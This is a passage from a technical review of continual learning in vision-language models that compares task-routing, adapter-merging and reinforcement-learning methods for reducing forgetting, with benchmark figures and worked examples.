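That explains poor learning but not forgetting, and on two of the streams L2P forgot more than twice as much as sequential fine-tuning. The model may have selected the wrong prompts, or later tasks may have changed prompts that earlier tasks also used. Smith and colleagues do not report results for DualPrompt when it is given the correct expert prompt at test time, which would have shown how much selection mattered.

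MoE-Adapters uses a router, a small trained network that scores a set of adapters, called experts, and combines the outputs of the few that score highest. The original method has to infer the task first, so Gao and colleagues adapted it to use a single router for all tasks, with 14 experts, four of them active at a time. With BLIP, it ended at 69.9% on a long stream of seven combined tasks, 64.5% on a long stream of Visual Genome tasks, and 80.1% on a short stream of five cleaner tasks. A single LoRA adapter did better on the two long streams (75.4% and 69.2%) and worse on the short one (71.5%).

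Scores on the combined tasks fell 27.1 points from their earlier best. Adding those points back gives an average of about 93% just after each task was learned, so the experts had enough capacity to learn the concepts. They lacked protection against forgetting, which would explain why ZAF's outside-data penalty helped them so much. The rerun is weaker evidence about the original method, because a router shared by all tasks can itself forget which experts to use.

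### Captions that need several skills

Smith and colleagues objected to routing because one caption may need several skills at once. False captions are also hard to route. If a caption describes "a brown dog under a couch" but the dog is black, a router would almost have to detect the wrong colour before it could select colour as the skill to use.

L2P and MoE-Adapters both use several parts at once, which avoids having to choose just one. But parts trained at different times may not work well together. The colour adapter, for example, was trained before the spatial one existed. If both adapters shift a layer's output in the same direction, the combined shift is larger than either task required.

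Routing is more promising for multimodal large language models, whose instructions often reveal the task. On CoIN's eight varied tasks, *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* reports final averages of 43.0% for L2P and 43.1% for DualPrompt, compared with 29.1% for sequential fine-tuning. Both methods did worse than fine-tuning on ConStruct-VL. The two comparisons use different models as well as different tasks, but one would expect this reversal if matching works better when tasks look different.

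### CRAM routes by instruction, then by image

*CRAM* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) bases its router on two observations about LLaVA-1.5. First, training on one answer format badly damaged performance on the same questions in other formats. Second, visual skills partly carried over between tasks. While the model trained on captions for photographs taken by blind people, its score on another set of captioned photographs stayed above its original level, though below what direct training achieved. CRAM therefore separates tasks whose instructions differ and lets tasks with similar instructions share adapters.

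A frozen CLIP text encoder turns each instruction into a vector. CRAM keeps a centre for each group of instructions, which is the average of the vectors assigned to it. During training, it compares a new instruction with all the centres and looks at the gap between the two highest similarities:

$$\Delta = s_{(1)}-s_{(2)}.$$

If an instruction's similarity to the closest group exceeds its similarity to the second closest by more than 0.1, it joins the closest group. Otherwise it starts a new one. Because the rule depends only on this gap, an instruction with similarities of 0.35 and 0.20 joins an existing group despite the weak match, while one with 0.95 and 0.90 starts a new group even though two existing groups fit well. At inference, CRAM simply uses the closest group.

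Each task then gets a new expert within its group, sized to what the older experts lack. CRAM trains a temporary adapter of rank 48 for the first 5% of the steps and breaks its weight change into directions, ordered by strength. It drops the weak ones. It also drops any direction v that overlaps with the input directions the group's older experts already use. If QQᵀ projects onto those directions, the new part of v is

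$$\alpha=\frac{\|(I-QQ^{\top})v\|}{\|v\|}.$$

CRAM keeps v only if α is above 0.99. A unit-length direction whose projection onto the span of the old directions has length 0.6 has α = 0.8, so CRAM discards it. On the six UCIT tasks, the experts ended up with an average rank of 7.94.

The image determines how much each expert in the group contributes. Every expert has a centroid w, which starts as the average image vector from the first 5% of training, then changes during the rest of the task and stays frozen afterwards. For an image vector ξ, the expert's weight is proportional to

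$$\rho=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\xi-w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=2.$$

An image at distances 1 and 3 from two centroids gets scores of 0.88 and 0.32, so the experts contribute 73% and 27%. A further penalty reduces the new expert's response to input directions that older experts use, to keep the experts from adding up in the same direction. The penalty is stronger for images that rely more on the older experts.

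### How well CRAM works

CRAM's final accuracy on UCIT was 74.7%, against 73.1% for its closest competitor, SAME, which stabilises a shared set of experts and their router. Over five random seeds, the averages were 74.7% and 72.6%, so the lead is small but consistent. CRAM's average forgetting was 1.4 points, compared with 4.7 for SAME and 18.6 for an ordinary mixture of LoRA experts.

CRAM reached 64.9% on the five fields from the MLLM-CL benchmark, and the next best method, DISCO, reached 60.3%. DISCO stores task-specific parameters and matches inputs to them. On TriGap, a longer benchmark whose ten tasks include medical images, charts, molecules and flood scenes, CRAM initially led DISCO by 1.25 points. Tang and colleagues then corrected an error in the public evaluation code, which had looked up correct answers by ID number alone, although the 3,000 molecule questions had only 1,576 distinct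 IDs. The corrected averages are 49.95% for CRAM and 48.98% for DISCO.

Adding CRAM's components one at a time on UCIT shows that the instruction groups contribute most:

| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixture of LoRA experts of similar size | 53.3 |
| With instruction groups | 66.4 |
| With groups and adaptive expert size | 68.9 |
| Full method, adding image centroids and the penalty | 74.7 |
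| Full method, but cosine similarity to centroids | 55.3 |
| Full method, but centroids that start at zero | 57.3 |

The last two rows, which use poor image routers, both score more than ten points below the version without centroids. Cosine similarity probably fails because it varies too little between images. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 would give two experts 53% and 47% of the weight, so the router would barely favor one over the other.

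The penalty on shared directions mainly helps the model retain old skills. Without it, accuracy on each task just after training was slightly higher (76.4% instead of 75.7%), but forgetting rose from 1.4 to 6.7 points.

Tang and colleagues also tested the router with four paraphrases of every instruction. It assigned 99.98% of them to the same group as the original instruction, and average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. But the paraphrases kept the required answer format, which is probably the strongest clue to the group. The 99.98% figure measures how often the router repeated its original choice, not whether that choice was right.

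A harder test used three counting tasks about pictures of simple shapes. The first asked for the total of two kinds of object, the second asked for the number of one kind, and the third asked whether there were more of one kind than the other. CRAM grouped the first two because both require a number, and isolated the third, which requires yes or no. It averaged 80.5%, while a version with a single group averaged 38.5% and fell to 9.0% on the first task. So routing can work when tasks share visual skills, provided their wording still distinguishes them.

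ConStruct-VL provides neither of the clues CRAM uses to identify a task. All its tasks require the same yes-or-no judgement, and their photographs come from the same collections. CRAM would probably group most of the captions together and then have little basis in the images for distinguishing colour tasks from position tasks.

### Other signals for choosing a part

HiDe-LLaVA, an earlier method, compares the image and the text with stored anchors for each task. It uses the match to select task-specific adapters only in the model's top layer. It fuses the adapters in the lower layers because those layers are thought to hold more general knowledge. In tests by Tang and colleagues, it reached 60.1% on UCIT. In the corrected TriGap results, it scored 33.5%, below the 38.3% of a single unprotected adapter, so fusing the lower layers may not work well over ten varied tasks.

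Zhao and colleagues, who built the MLLM-CL benchmark, keep a separate adapter for each task and use a multimodal language model as the router. This router can process the whole question and image instead of comparing two summary vectors, but it requires an extra pass through a large model.

*Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation* introduces DRAPE, which stores a small network for each task instead of a fixed prompt. The network generates a new prompt for every input. It condenses the instruction into ten vectors, uses cross-attention to add the relevant image patches to each, and places the results in front of the frozen language model's input. To choose a network, DRAPE joins the input's CLIP text and image vectors into one and picks the task whose prototype is most similar. Each prototype starts as the average of its task's joined vectors. A short training step then adjusts it so that the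 task's inputs are closer to it than to the prototypes of earlier tasks.

DRAPE is the only one of these methods with a direct measurement of how much routing errors lower performance. On CoIN, the final average was 67.5% with the router, 68.2% when the model was given the correct network for every input, and 57.7% when it always used the latest network. The router achieved about 93% of the possible gain over always using the latest network. It often confused GQA and VQA v2, two datasets of general questions about photographs, and sent some science questions to the networks for VQA v2 and for reading book covers. These mistakes lowered the average only slightly, probably because the wrong network had learned a similar skill.

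In the ablations, choosing the right network seemed to matter more than tailoring its prompt to each image. The average fell by ten points without routing and by 1.2 points without the image cross-attention.

DRAPE reached 69.4% on UCIT, but this doesn't show that it is worse than CRAM. ModalPrompt scores 52.5% in one paper and 67.9% in the other, while a single unprotected adapter scores 61.2% in the first and 37.9% in the second. Differences in training and evaluation between the papers change scores by more than the gap between DRAPE and CRAM.

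### Choosing skills instead of tasks

*RECAP* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) chooses several skills in order instead of choosing a task. At each stage, a language model summarises typical training instructions and web search results into short text cards. Domain cards hold background knowledge, format cards describe the expected answer, and reasoning cards list the steps for solving a kind of question. For "How many red cubes are to the left of the sphere?", the steps might be visual recognition, spatial reasoning and counting.

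Each step has its own module, and the model applies the modules in sequence. With two modules A₁ and A₂, an input x becomes

$$(I+A_2)(I+A_1)x = x + A_1x + A_2x + A_2A_1x.$$

Adding two adapters would give only the first three terms. The last term applies the second skill to the result of the first, so the model can count the objects that spatial reasoning has identified.

A skill such as counting recurs in many tasks, and later training could overwrite it. RECAP writes each module as A = UCV, where tasks share U and V but each stage has its own small core C. Before training a recurring skill again, it ranks the shared directions by how strongly the old cores use them. It protects the top directions and frees the rest for new learning. For example, if three directions carry 80%, 15% and 5% of the strength and the method must preserve 90%, it protects the first two and frees the third.

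This design is the most direct answer to the objection about mixed captions. For "a brown dog under a couch", RECAP could use recognition, colour and position skills in turn. It still has to identify the task on a smaller scale, because for each skill it must pick the core from one training stage, using the instruction, the retrieved cards, the image and the preceding steps. Hu, Zhou and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on multimodal instruction benchmarks, but these usually contain far clearer clues to the task than a caption does.

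### Merging the parts into one

If the trainer merges all the adapters into one, the model doesn't need to choose between them. But an old adapter may also depend on other parts of the model that have changed since. Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Projector Forgets Too*. They trained the projector and a LoRA adapter together on the six UCIT tasks in sequence and saved both after each task. They then went back to old tasks and restored only one of the two.

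With the old adapter restored but the newest projector kept, the model was less accurate than the full old model on some tasks, including diagram puzzles and captioning photographs taken by blind people. Both used the adapter trained on that task, so the gap came from the projector. On arithmetic about pictured shapes, restoring only LLaVA's old projector worked better than restoring only its old adapter.

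Zhu and colleagues had found little forgetting when they trained a projector alone. Both results can be right, because a projector and an adapter that train together adjust to each other. An old adapter may then fail with a new projector even if neither changed much. The test is therefore clearer evidence of a mismatch between parts than of forgetting inside the projector. DRAPE's results also point to the projector. Without DRAPE's protection for the shared projector, the final average on CoIN fell by 2.6 points, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 94.2% to 83.6%.

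A method that selects adapters must therefore keep every other part fixed or save separate versions of it. JoMe, proposed by Gao, Jia and colleagues, merges its adapters but saves a projector for each task and still routes between them. It weights the projectors' outputs by how similar an image is to each task's average image vector. If the similarities to two tasks are 0.8 and 0.6, their projectors get 88% and 12% of the weight.

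To merge the adapters, it looks for a single weight change τ that gives each layer nearly the same output on every task as that task's own change τᵢ. With the layer's inputs for task i in the rows of Xᵢ, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|X_i(\tau-\tau_i)\|^2,
\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad
\tau^{*}_t=H_t^{-1}\big(H_{t-1}\tau^{*}_{t-1}+X_t^{\top}X_t\,\tau_t\big),$$

where Hₜ is the sum of all the XᵢᵀXᵢ so far. The update needs only the previous merged change, the running matrix and the current task's data, so the trainer can discard old inputs. It requires no further gradient training.

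For example, suppose a layer has a single weight. Task 1 requires a change of +1 and has total squared input 9, while task 2 requires −1 and has total squared input 1. The merged change is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, with a total squared error of 3.6, compared with 10 for a plain average of the two changes, which is 0. But the merged change is close to the one task 1 requires and has the opposite sign to the one task 2 requires. If the two tasks used entirely different input directions, one merged adapter could reproduce both changes exactly. Colour and spatial captions probably share many directions, so merging their adapters would often require a compromise.

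The formula is also exact only when a layer's inputs are fixed, but merging changes the inputs to every layer after the first. JoMe still beat the best earlier method on UCIT by up to 5.4 percentage points with LLaVA-1.5 and 1.7 with InternVL.

ConDU (2025), a merging method for CLIP, also uses some routing. It merges the models for separate tasks into one, but stores a small "trigger" for each task that recovers an approximation of that task's original model. At inference, it compares the input with stored prototypes to choose which recovered models to use.

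### When tasks overlap

Most routing methods assume that each input belongs to one task, but the boundaries between tasks are often arbitrary. If a router mistakenly classifies a GQA question as VQA v2, the benchmark counts an error, but the answer may be just as good. Tasks also overlap in CRAM, where later tasks in a group tend to need smaller experts because earlier experts already cover part of the skill. Over a stream of 16 tasks, some repeated or closely related, CRAM trained 89.5 million weights, compared with 195.4 million for a fixed-size expert per task.

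Overlap does more harm when it appears in the training data. In the mixed stream that Che and colleagues built, one method that distributes inputs among several adapters scored eight points below a single plain adapter. If one batch of data covers several skills, training may not produce a separate adapter for each skill that the model can select later.

None of this tests whether a model can combine skills it learned separately. Each false caption in ConStruct-VL changes only one concept, and CoIN and UCIT score each dataset separately. A suitable test would train a model on colours and positions in separate tasks, then ask for the colour of the object under the couch. A router that picks a single adapter could score well on both tasks but fail that question.

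### Do stored averages count as old data?

The methods keep the following, apart from the pretrained model:

| Method | What decides which parts to use | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | Similarity to learned keys | Prompts and keys |
| DualPrompt | Similarity to learned keys | A general prompt, expert prompts and keys |
| MoE-Adapters | A trained router | Experts and the router |
| HiDe-LLaVA | Image and text anchors | Fused adapters, and top-layer adapters and anchors per task |
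| CRAM | Instruction group, then image | Experts, group centres with counts, image centroids |
| DRAPE | Instruction and image together | A prompt network and prototype per task, a shared projector and its feature matrices |
| RECAP | Retrieved text cards | Cards, their prototypes, skill modules and cores |
| JoMe | Image, for projectors only | A projector and prototype per task, a merged adapter, feature matrices |
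| ConDU | Prototypes | A unified model, task triggers, prototypes |

All of these methods are data-free in the sense that they store no complete examples. An average over thousands of image vectors shows the general look of a task but little about any one picture. An average over fewer examples gives less protection. The centre of a new CRAM group is the vector of a single instruction, and it remains a compressed copy of that instruction if no others join. Smith and colleagues ruled out REMIND because it stores compressed training data, and the same reasoning would apply here. The XᵀX matrices in JoMe have a similar weakness. If such a matrix is built from one input vector, that vector can be recovered from it except for its sign.

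These matrices are also large. At LLaVA's width of 4,096, each holds about 16.8 million numbers, 128 times as many as a rank-16 adapter for a square layer of that width.

RECAP's cards contain readable text based on old instructions. If those instructions came from patients or private users, the cards could repeat sensitive details, and the web searches used to build the cards could expose those details. A data owner could review or edit the cards before passing them on, which is much harder to do with a vector. L2P, DualPrompt and MoE-Adapters keep only trained weights, with no stored averages or text, but on ConStruct-VL's seven combined tasks all three ended below a BLIP model with no further training.

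## Do larger models and reinforcement learning reduce forgetting?

With routing, penalties and replay, the model still learns to imitate a fixed answer to each question. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that this prevents most forgetting, while others still find a great deal of it.

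### Imitating an answer and sampling one

In supervised fine-tuning, each step raises the probability of the reference answer, however unlikely the model was to write it. Most of the reinforcement learning studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model samples a group of answers to each question. Each answer i earns a reward rᵢ, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then pushes the answer's log-probability up or down in proportion to its advantage,

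$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σᵣ its standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, there is no advantage to act on and the question leaves the weights unchanged.

Suppose the question is what a dog is lying on, and both "couch" and "sofa" are right. The model starts with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The reference answer is "sofa", and supervised training moves the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9. With a checker that accepts either word, GRPO changes nothing. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model π has moved from its starting point π₀:

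$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36, for the supervised model and zero for the GRPO model. The order of the two models being compared matters, since swapping them gives 1.15 for the supervised model.

Now suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.6 for "couch", 0.2 for "sofa" and 0.2 for the wrong answer "chair". Dropping "chair" and rescaling gives 0.75 for "couch" and 0.25 for "sofa". *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that this rescaled distribution is closer to the starting one than any other distribution that contains only right answers. Its divergence, in the swapped order, is 0.22, compared with 1.61 for always answering "sofa". The paper also proves that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient methods such as GRPO converge to the closest fully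 correct solution.

This argument applies only when a question has several right answers. A ConStruct-VL caption has only one right answer, yes or no, so both kinds of training push the model toward the same final answers. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach "yes" through many different texts, so results from such models may not apply to BLIP.

### Seven visual tasks in sequence

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the main test on a multimodal model in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven datasets, one after another, without keeping old examples. The datasets covered science questions, text in photographs, questions from blind people, general questions about photographs, geometry problems, pathology images and computer-generated scenes. Besides GRPO, they tried RLOO and ReMax,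 two related methods that calculate the advantage differently.

Scores in the table are percentages, and forgetting is the average drop from each task's best score, in percentage points. The last three columns show general ability when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. MMMU has college-level questions with images, MMLU-Pro has hard text questions, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture.

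| Training | Final accuracy | Forgetting | MMMU | MMLU-Pro | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | – | 52.1 | 47.5 | 86.6 |
| Supervised, in sequence | 54.0 | 10.4 | 40.1 | 30.6 | 81.4 |
| GRPO, in sequence | 60.0 | 2.3 | 54.2 | 48.3 | 88.5 |
| RLOO, in sequence | 59.6 | 2.1 | 53.7 | 45.1 | 88.2 |
| ReMax, in sequence | 53.9 | 3.8 | 48.7 | 35.4 | 85.2 |
| Supervised, joint | 62.9 | – | 47.8 | 33.2 | 84.9 |

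GRPO came within 2.9 points of joint training and slightly improved general ability. Lai and colleagues average forgetting over all seven tasks, including the last. Averaging over the first six would give 12.1 points for supervised training and 2.7 for GRPO. Adding back the forgotten points gives an average best score of 64.4% for supervised training and 62.3% for GRPO, so GRPO learned almost as much and forgot less. The exception was pathology, where GRPO ended at 41.3% and supervised training at 62.2%.

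Forgetting doesn't explain all of the six-point gap in final accuracy. On geometry, the untrained model scored 37.7%, GRPO 38.4% and sequential supervised training 20.2%. Joint supervised training scored even lower, at 18.1%, so the order of the tasks can't explain the drop. GRPO trained without step-by-step reasoning scored only 23.8% on geometry but still averaged 59.4% over all seven tasks. Reasoning therefore seems to preserve geometry accuracy in particular, while most of GRPO's advantage remains without it.

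Lai and colleagues also used different learning rates: 0.00001 for supervised training and a tenth of that for reinforcement learning. A lower rate greatly reduced forgetting in the LLaVA runs by Hwang and colleagues, so part of the difference here may come from the learning rate rather than from rewards.

Studies of text models have tested this objection. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between keeping old abilities and learning the new task. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning still kept more of their old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting under supervised training, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after more passes through the data.

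### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting under any kind of training. They first used a small network that could classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone, counting an answer as correct if it and the digit shown were both even or both odd. This rule allowed many equally correct solutions, and they measured how much the network forgot about clothing.

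KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's images, predicted forgetting best. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%, even when weighted by Fisher information as in EWC, and changes in internal activations explained 52% to 55%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes only the small network's 96%.

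They also constructed the labels that would keep the small network as close as possible to its starting point while making every answer correct. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. If that holds for larger models, rewards aren't essential for reducing forgetting, and reinforcement learning helps because it tends to find solutions close to the starting point.

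A trainer without old data could use this measure, because it needs only the starting model and the new task's inputs. But nobody has yet explained why changes on new inputs should predict losses on old ones. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a related limit for scores between 0 and 1:

$$|\text{change in average score}|\le \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x))}\Big].$$

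For example, a divergence of 0.02 on every question allows a change of at most 20 points. But each x in this formula is a question from the old task, which the trainer doesn't have.

Learning without Forgetting also penalises this kind of divergence on new inputs, but it pulls the model towards its old answers even when they are wrong. Reinforcement learning instead moves the model away from wrong answers, and the model can keep the relative probabilities it already assigned to the right ones.

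### Why would the model's own answers help?

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen language models with up to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on other tasks. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, supervised training raised the target score by 11.1 points but lowered the other scores by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the target score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

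They explain the difference with a simulation in which the ideal model is a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training minimises the KL divergence from this ideal to the model, which penalises the model for missing any part of the ideal. Reinforcement learning minimises the KL divergence from the model to the ideal, which penalises the model for producing anything outside the ideal.

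If the model has a single curve, supervised training forgets less because it stretches the curve over both peaks. Overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64, compared with 0.70 for reinforcement learning. If the model starts with two curves, reinforcement learning can move one to the new task and leave the other in place, while supervised training takes probability from the old curve, and its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are closer to the two-curve case. The simulation illustrates how this could happen, but a language model's skills may not separate as neatly as two curves.

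Lai and colleagues offer a different explanation. GRPO makes no update when all the sampled answers to a question get the same reward, so it skips questions the model has already mastered or can't yet answer. Supervised training changes the weights for those questions too, which may disturb old skills.

Two experiments count against explanations that depend on the advantage calculation. Chen and colleagues tried REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare rewards within a group. With it, Llama gained 8.6 points on general knowledge and lost nothing elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on chemistry questions. The methods used either the model's own answers or fixed ones, with or without wrong answers as negative examples. Both methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, and negative examples made little difference.

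Neither experiment fully rules out the account of Lai and colleagues. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE also makes no update when every answer is wrong, so it still skips the hardest questions. But skipping them isn't enough to prevent forgetting. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had the starting model answer the training questions once, discarded the wrong answers and trained on the rest. This also leaves out questions the model can't answer, yet it caused severe forgetting. When Lai and colleagues removed the hardest questions before GRPO began, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

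The experiment with one-off answers is also hard to reconcile with the distance account. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem implies that the starting model's correct answers come from the fully correct distribution closest to that model, so training on them should barely move it. Perhaps the model learned to prefer the particular wordings it had sampled, which would move it well past that distribution. Regenerating the answers would limit this, and when Chen and colleagues did so at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training caused little or no forgetting.

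The two groups therefore agree that training on a model's own recent answers reduces forgetting. They disagree about whether the model's distance from its starting point determines how much it forgets, since Chen and colleagues report that the two are not always linked in their experiments. Neither group attributes the reduction mainly to an explicit KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues used none, and Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference, except when they trained Llama on instruction following. Lai and colleagues also reached 59.5% without the penalty, though training became unstable and they had to restart it several times.

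### Training on earlier checkpoints' answers

Trajectory-mixed supervision (TMS) is designed to give the same benefit without a reward or a checker. Khan and colleagues first run ordinary supervised training, save ten versions of the model along the way, and have each version answer every training question. They then return to the starting model and train it on a mixture of these answers (75%) and the original reference answers (25%). Many of the targets are therefore answers that a partly trained model would write itself.

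These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, in per cent. The first column shows accuracy on mathematics after training on mathematics, and the other two show scores on science and reading benchmarks that were not used in training.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 80.5 | 53.6 |
| Supervised | 80.3 | 42.7 | 24.1 |
| On the starting model's answers | 77.4 | 51.8 | 33.1 |
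| On the final supervised model's answers | 79.6 | 45.2 | 28.4 |
| GRPO | 81.5 | 80.2 | 53.1 |
| TMS | 81.1 | 79.2 | 51.7 |

TMS came close to GRPO on all three, and the mixture worked far better than answers from any single version. TMS uses only the current task's data, so it would suit training without old data. But Khan and colleagues trained text-only models, each on a single task, so TMS remains untested on a sequence of visual tasks.

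Their explanation is less well supported than their results. They attribute forgetting partly to a growing mismatch between the model and the fixed reference answers, which they measure as the loss on unseen questions from the same task. In one supervised run, this loss fell until step 1,000 and then rose. Science accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 45.2% over the whole run, but about two thirds of the drop came before step 1,000, while the mismatch was still shrinking.

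### Reinforcement learning with more forgetting

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found much more forgetting than Lai and colleagues. They trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and finance, in that order. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits each update by the probability of the whole answer instead of each word piece. Each cell shows average accuracy just after learning each task, then at the end:

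| Training | 2 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all weights | 64.3 → 43.1 | 66.4 → 46.3 | 58.2 → 40.2 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 62.3 → 53.0 | 51.9 → 46.3 | 70.9 → 59.1 |
| GRPO | 55.2 → 45.3 | 62.5 → 50.1 | 53.0 → 46.9 |
| GSPO | 63.4 → 44.1 | 73.5 → 56.6 | 72.7 → 50.8 |
| GSPO with replay | 63.7 → 55.3 | 72.3 → 69.4 | 72.4 → 68.2 |

GSPO lost between 17 and 22 points, about as much as full supervised training, which updates all the weights. Supervised training with LoRA also finished with a higher score than GRPO at two of the three model sizes. The largest GSPO model scored 3.2% on navigation at the end, while the version with replay scored 94.8%. Reinforcement learning protected general ability better. Across eleven other benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 57.3% before training, 45.7% after full supervised training, 50.5% after GRPO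 and 52.2% after GSPO.

The replay method, CoLiR, stores up to 80 prompts from each old task and has the current model answer them again. It prioritizes prompts for which earlier training most increased the probability of right answers and reduced that of wrong ones. Most of the benefit comes from replay itself, not from this selection. With the 4-billion-parameter model, replaying prompts chosen at random from the same filtered set reached 66.6%, compared with 69.4% for CoLiR and 56.6% for GSPO alone. CoLiR isn't data-free, because the stored prompts are old data.

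These results may differ from those of Lai and colleagues because the tasks differ. Lai and colleagues used only questions about images, and some required little new learning. On science questions, for example, the model already scored 90.5% before the training began. Navigation and puzzles may require larger changes to the model. The models and training settings also differ, and no experiment has shown which difference is responsible.

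### Robot-control models

Robot-control models, which build on vision-language models but turn a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements, provide a second test. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained one on three sets of tasks in sequence with LoRA and GRPO. Final success rates were 81.2%, 93.2% and 89.8%, within five percentage points of joint training, and average forgetting never exceeded one point. Adding EWC lowered success on the first set to 66.1%, because it hindered learning when there was little forgetting to prevent.

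Shrivastava, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SAMBAR*, report the opposite for models that imitate human demonstrations. After three new tasks, plain imitation had a 0% success rate on the first of them, and its success rate on the 32 original tasks had fallen from 93.9% to 12.9%. Mixing in stored demonstrations raised these rates to 100% and 95.4%. They also cite one study in which a small store of old examples nearly eliminated forgetting and another in which removing it caused severe forgetting. Their own method stores no demonstrations and instead penalizes changes to important weights, with a penalty that grows steadily for as long as the weights stay away from their old values. It achieved 84.0% on the first new task and 88.2% on the original tasks.

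The studies differ in more than their training signal. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the LoRA and GRPO recipe on their own model, it also ended at 0% on the first task and kept only 44.4% on the original ones. Their model could hardly do the new tasks at first, so it received no rewards, and they had to begin each task with a short period of imitation, whereas Hu and colleagues' model already succeeded more than half the time before training. Shrivastava and colleagues' model also produces continuous movements, and Hu and colleagues found that such models often need tighter limits on how much they can change. Reinforcement learning may therefore preserve old skills mainly when it refines something the model can already partly do.

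In both studies, the instruction also tells the model which task to perform, unlike a ConStruct-VL caption.

### Size, pretraining, LoRA and training signal

Luo and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of size, since they used one model family and the same tasks. Models trained with GSPO lost 19, 17 and 22 points as model size increased, so forgetting did not steadily decrease. Khan and colleagues found that supervised training lowered scores on other tasks by 26.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 39.2 points in the 3-billion-parameter version. The larger model started from higher scores, so its scores had further to fall.

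Hu and colleagues attribute part of their model's stability to its size. They argue that random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so new updates should rarely disturb old skills. When they replaced the model with one of 12 million weights, forgetting rose from 0.3 to 11.4 points. But the small network also differed in design and pretraining, and its final success rate was only 13.1%.

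Shrivastava and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of pretraining by comparing a model trained on 117 robot tasks with one trained on 32. After both learned by imitation to put a pot on a stove, the first still succeeded on 89.0% of its original tasks and the second on 56.1%. Broader pretraining may help, but the second model also trained on the new task for 10,000 steps, compared with 500 for the first, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of training length.

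Hu and colleagues tested LoRA's effect more directly. When they trained all the weights, still using GRPO, forgetting rose to 40.9 points. With a rank-512 adapter, it was only 0.6 points, although the adapter's weight changes had about the same average rank as those of full training. Low rank itself therefore doesn't explain the protection. The adapter's changes were about a tenth as large in total, so LoRA may help by keeping the changes small. LoRA isn't always necessary, since Lai and colleagues trained all the weights with GRPO and found little forgetting.

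The cleanest evidence is for the training signal's effect on forgetting. When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with imitation but kept LoRA and the pretrained model, forgetting rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points. The language-model experiments also separate the effect of training on the model's own answers from the effects of negative examples and KL penalties, but most train on a single new task after pretraining. A comparable experiment on a long sequence of visual tasks would train the same model and adapter in separate runs on fixed answers, on the model's fresh answers without negative examples, and with GRPO, tuning the learning rate for each.

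## Does steady accuracy show that an earlier skill is intact?

Suppose a vision-language model has learned to read charts. Given a bar chart of France's electricity supply and asked for the largest source, it finds the tallest bar and answers "nuclear". After training on other tasks, it gives the same answer from the wording alone, because nuclear power is the likely answer for France. Its test score hasn't changed, but on a chart for a month when most reactors were offline, it would probably still answer "nuclear". A model trained to match captions to photographs could likewise reject "a pink dog" without using the photograph, because dogs are rarely pink.

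Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove that the best model that ignores the image has a loss only slightly above the best possible one if the question almost gives away the answer. With Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer, the gap is

$$L_{\text{no image}}-L_{\text{best}} = I(A;V\mid Q),$$

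the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If nine in ten charts with the same question have the answer "nuclear" and the rest have "hydro", ignoring the chart raises the average loss by only 0.33.

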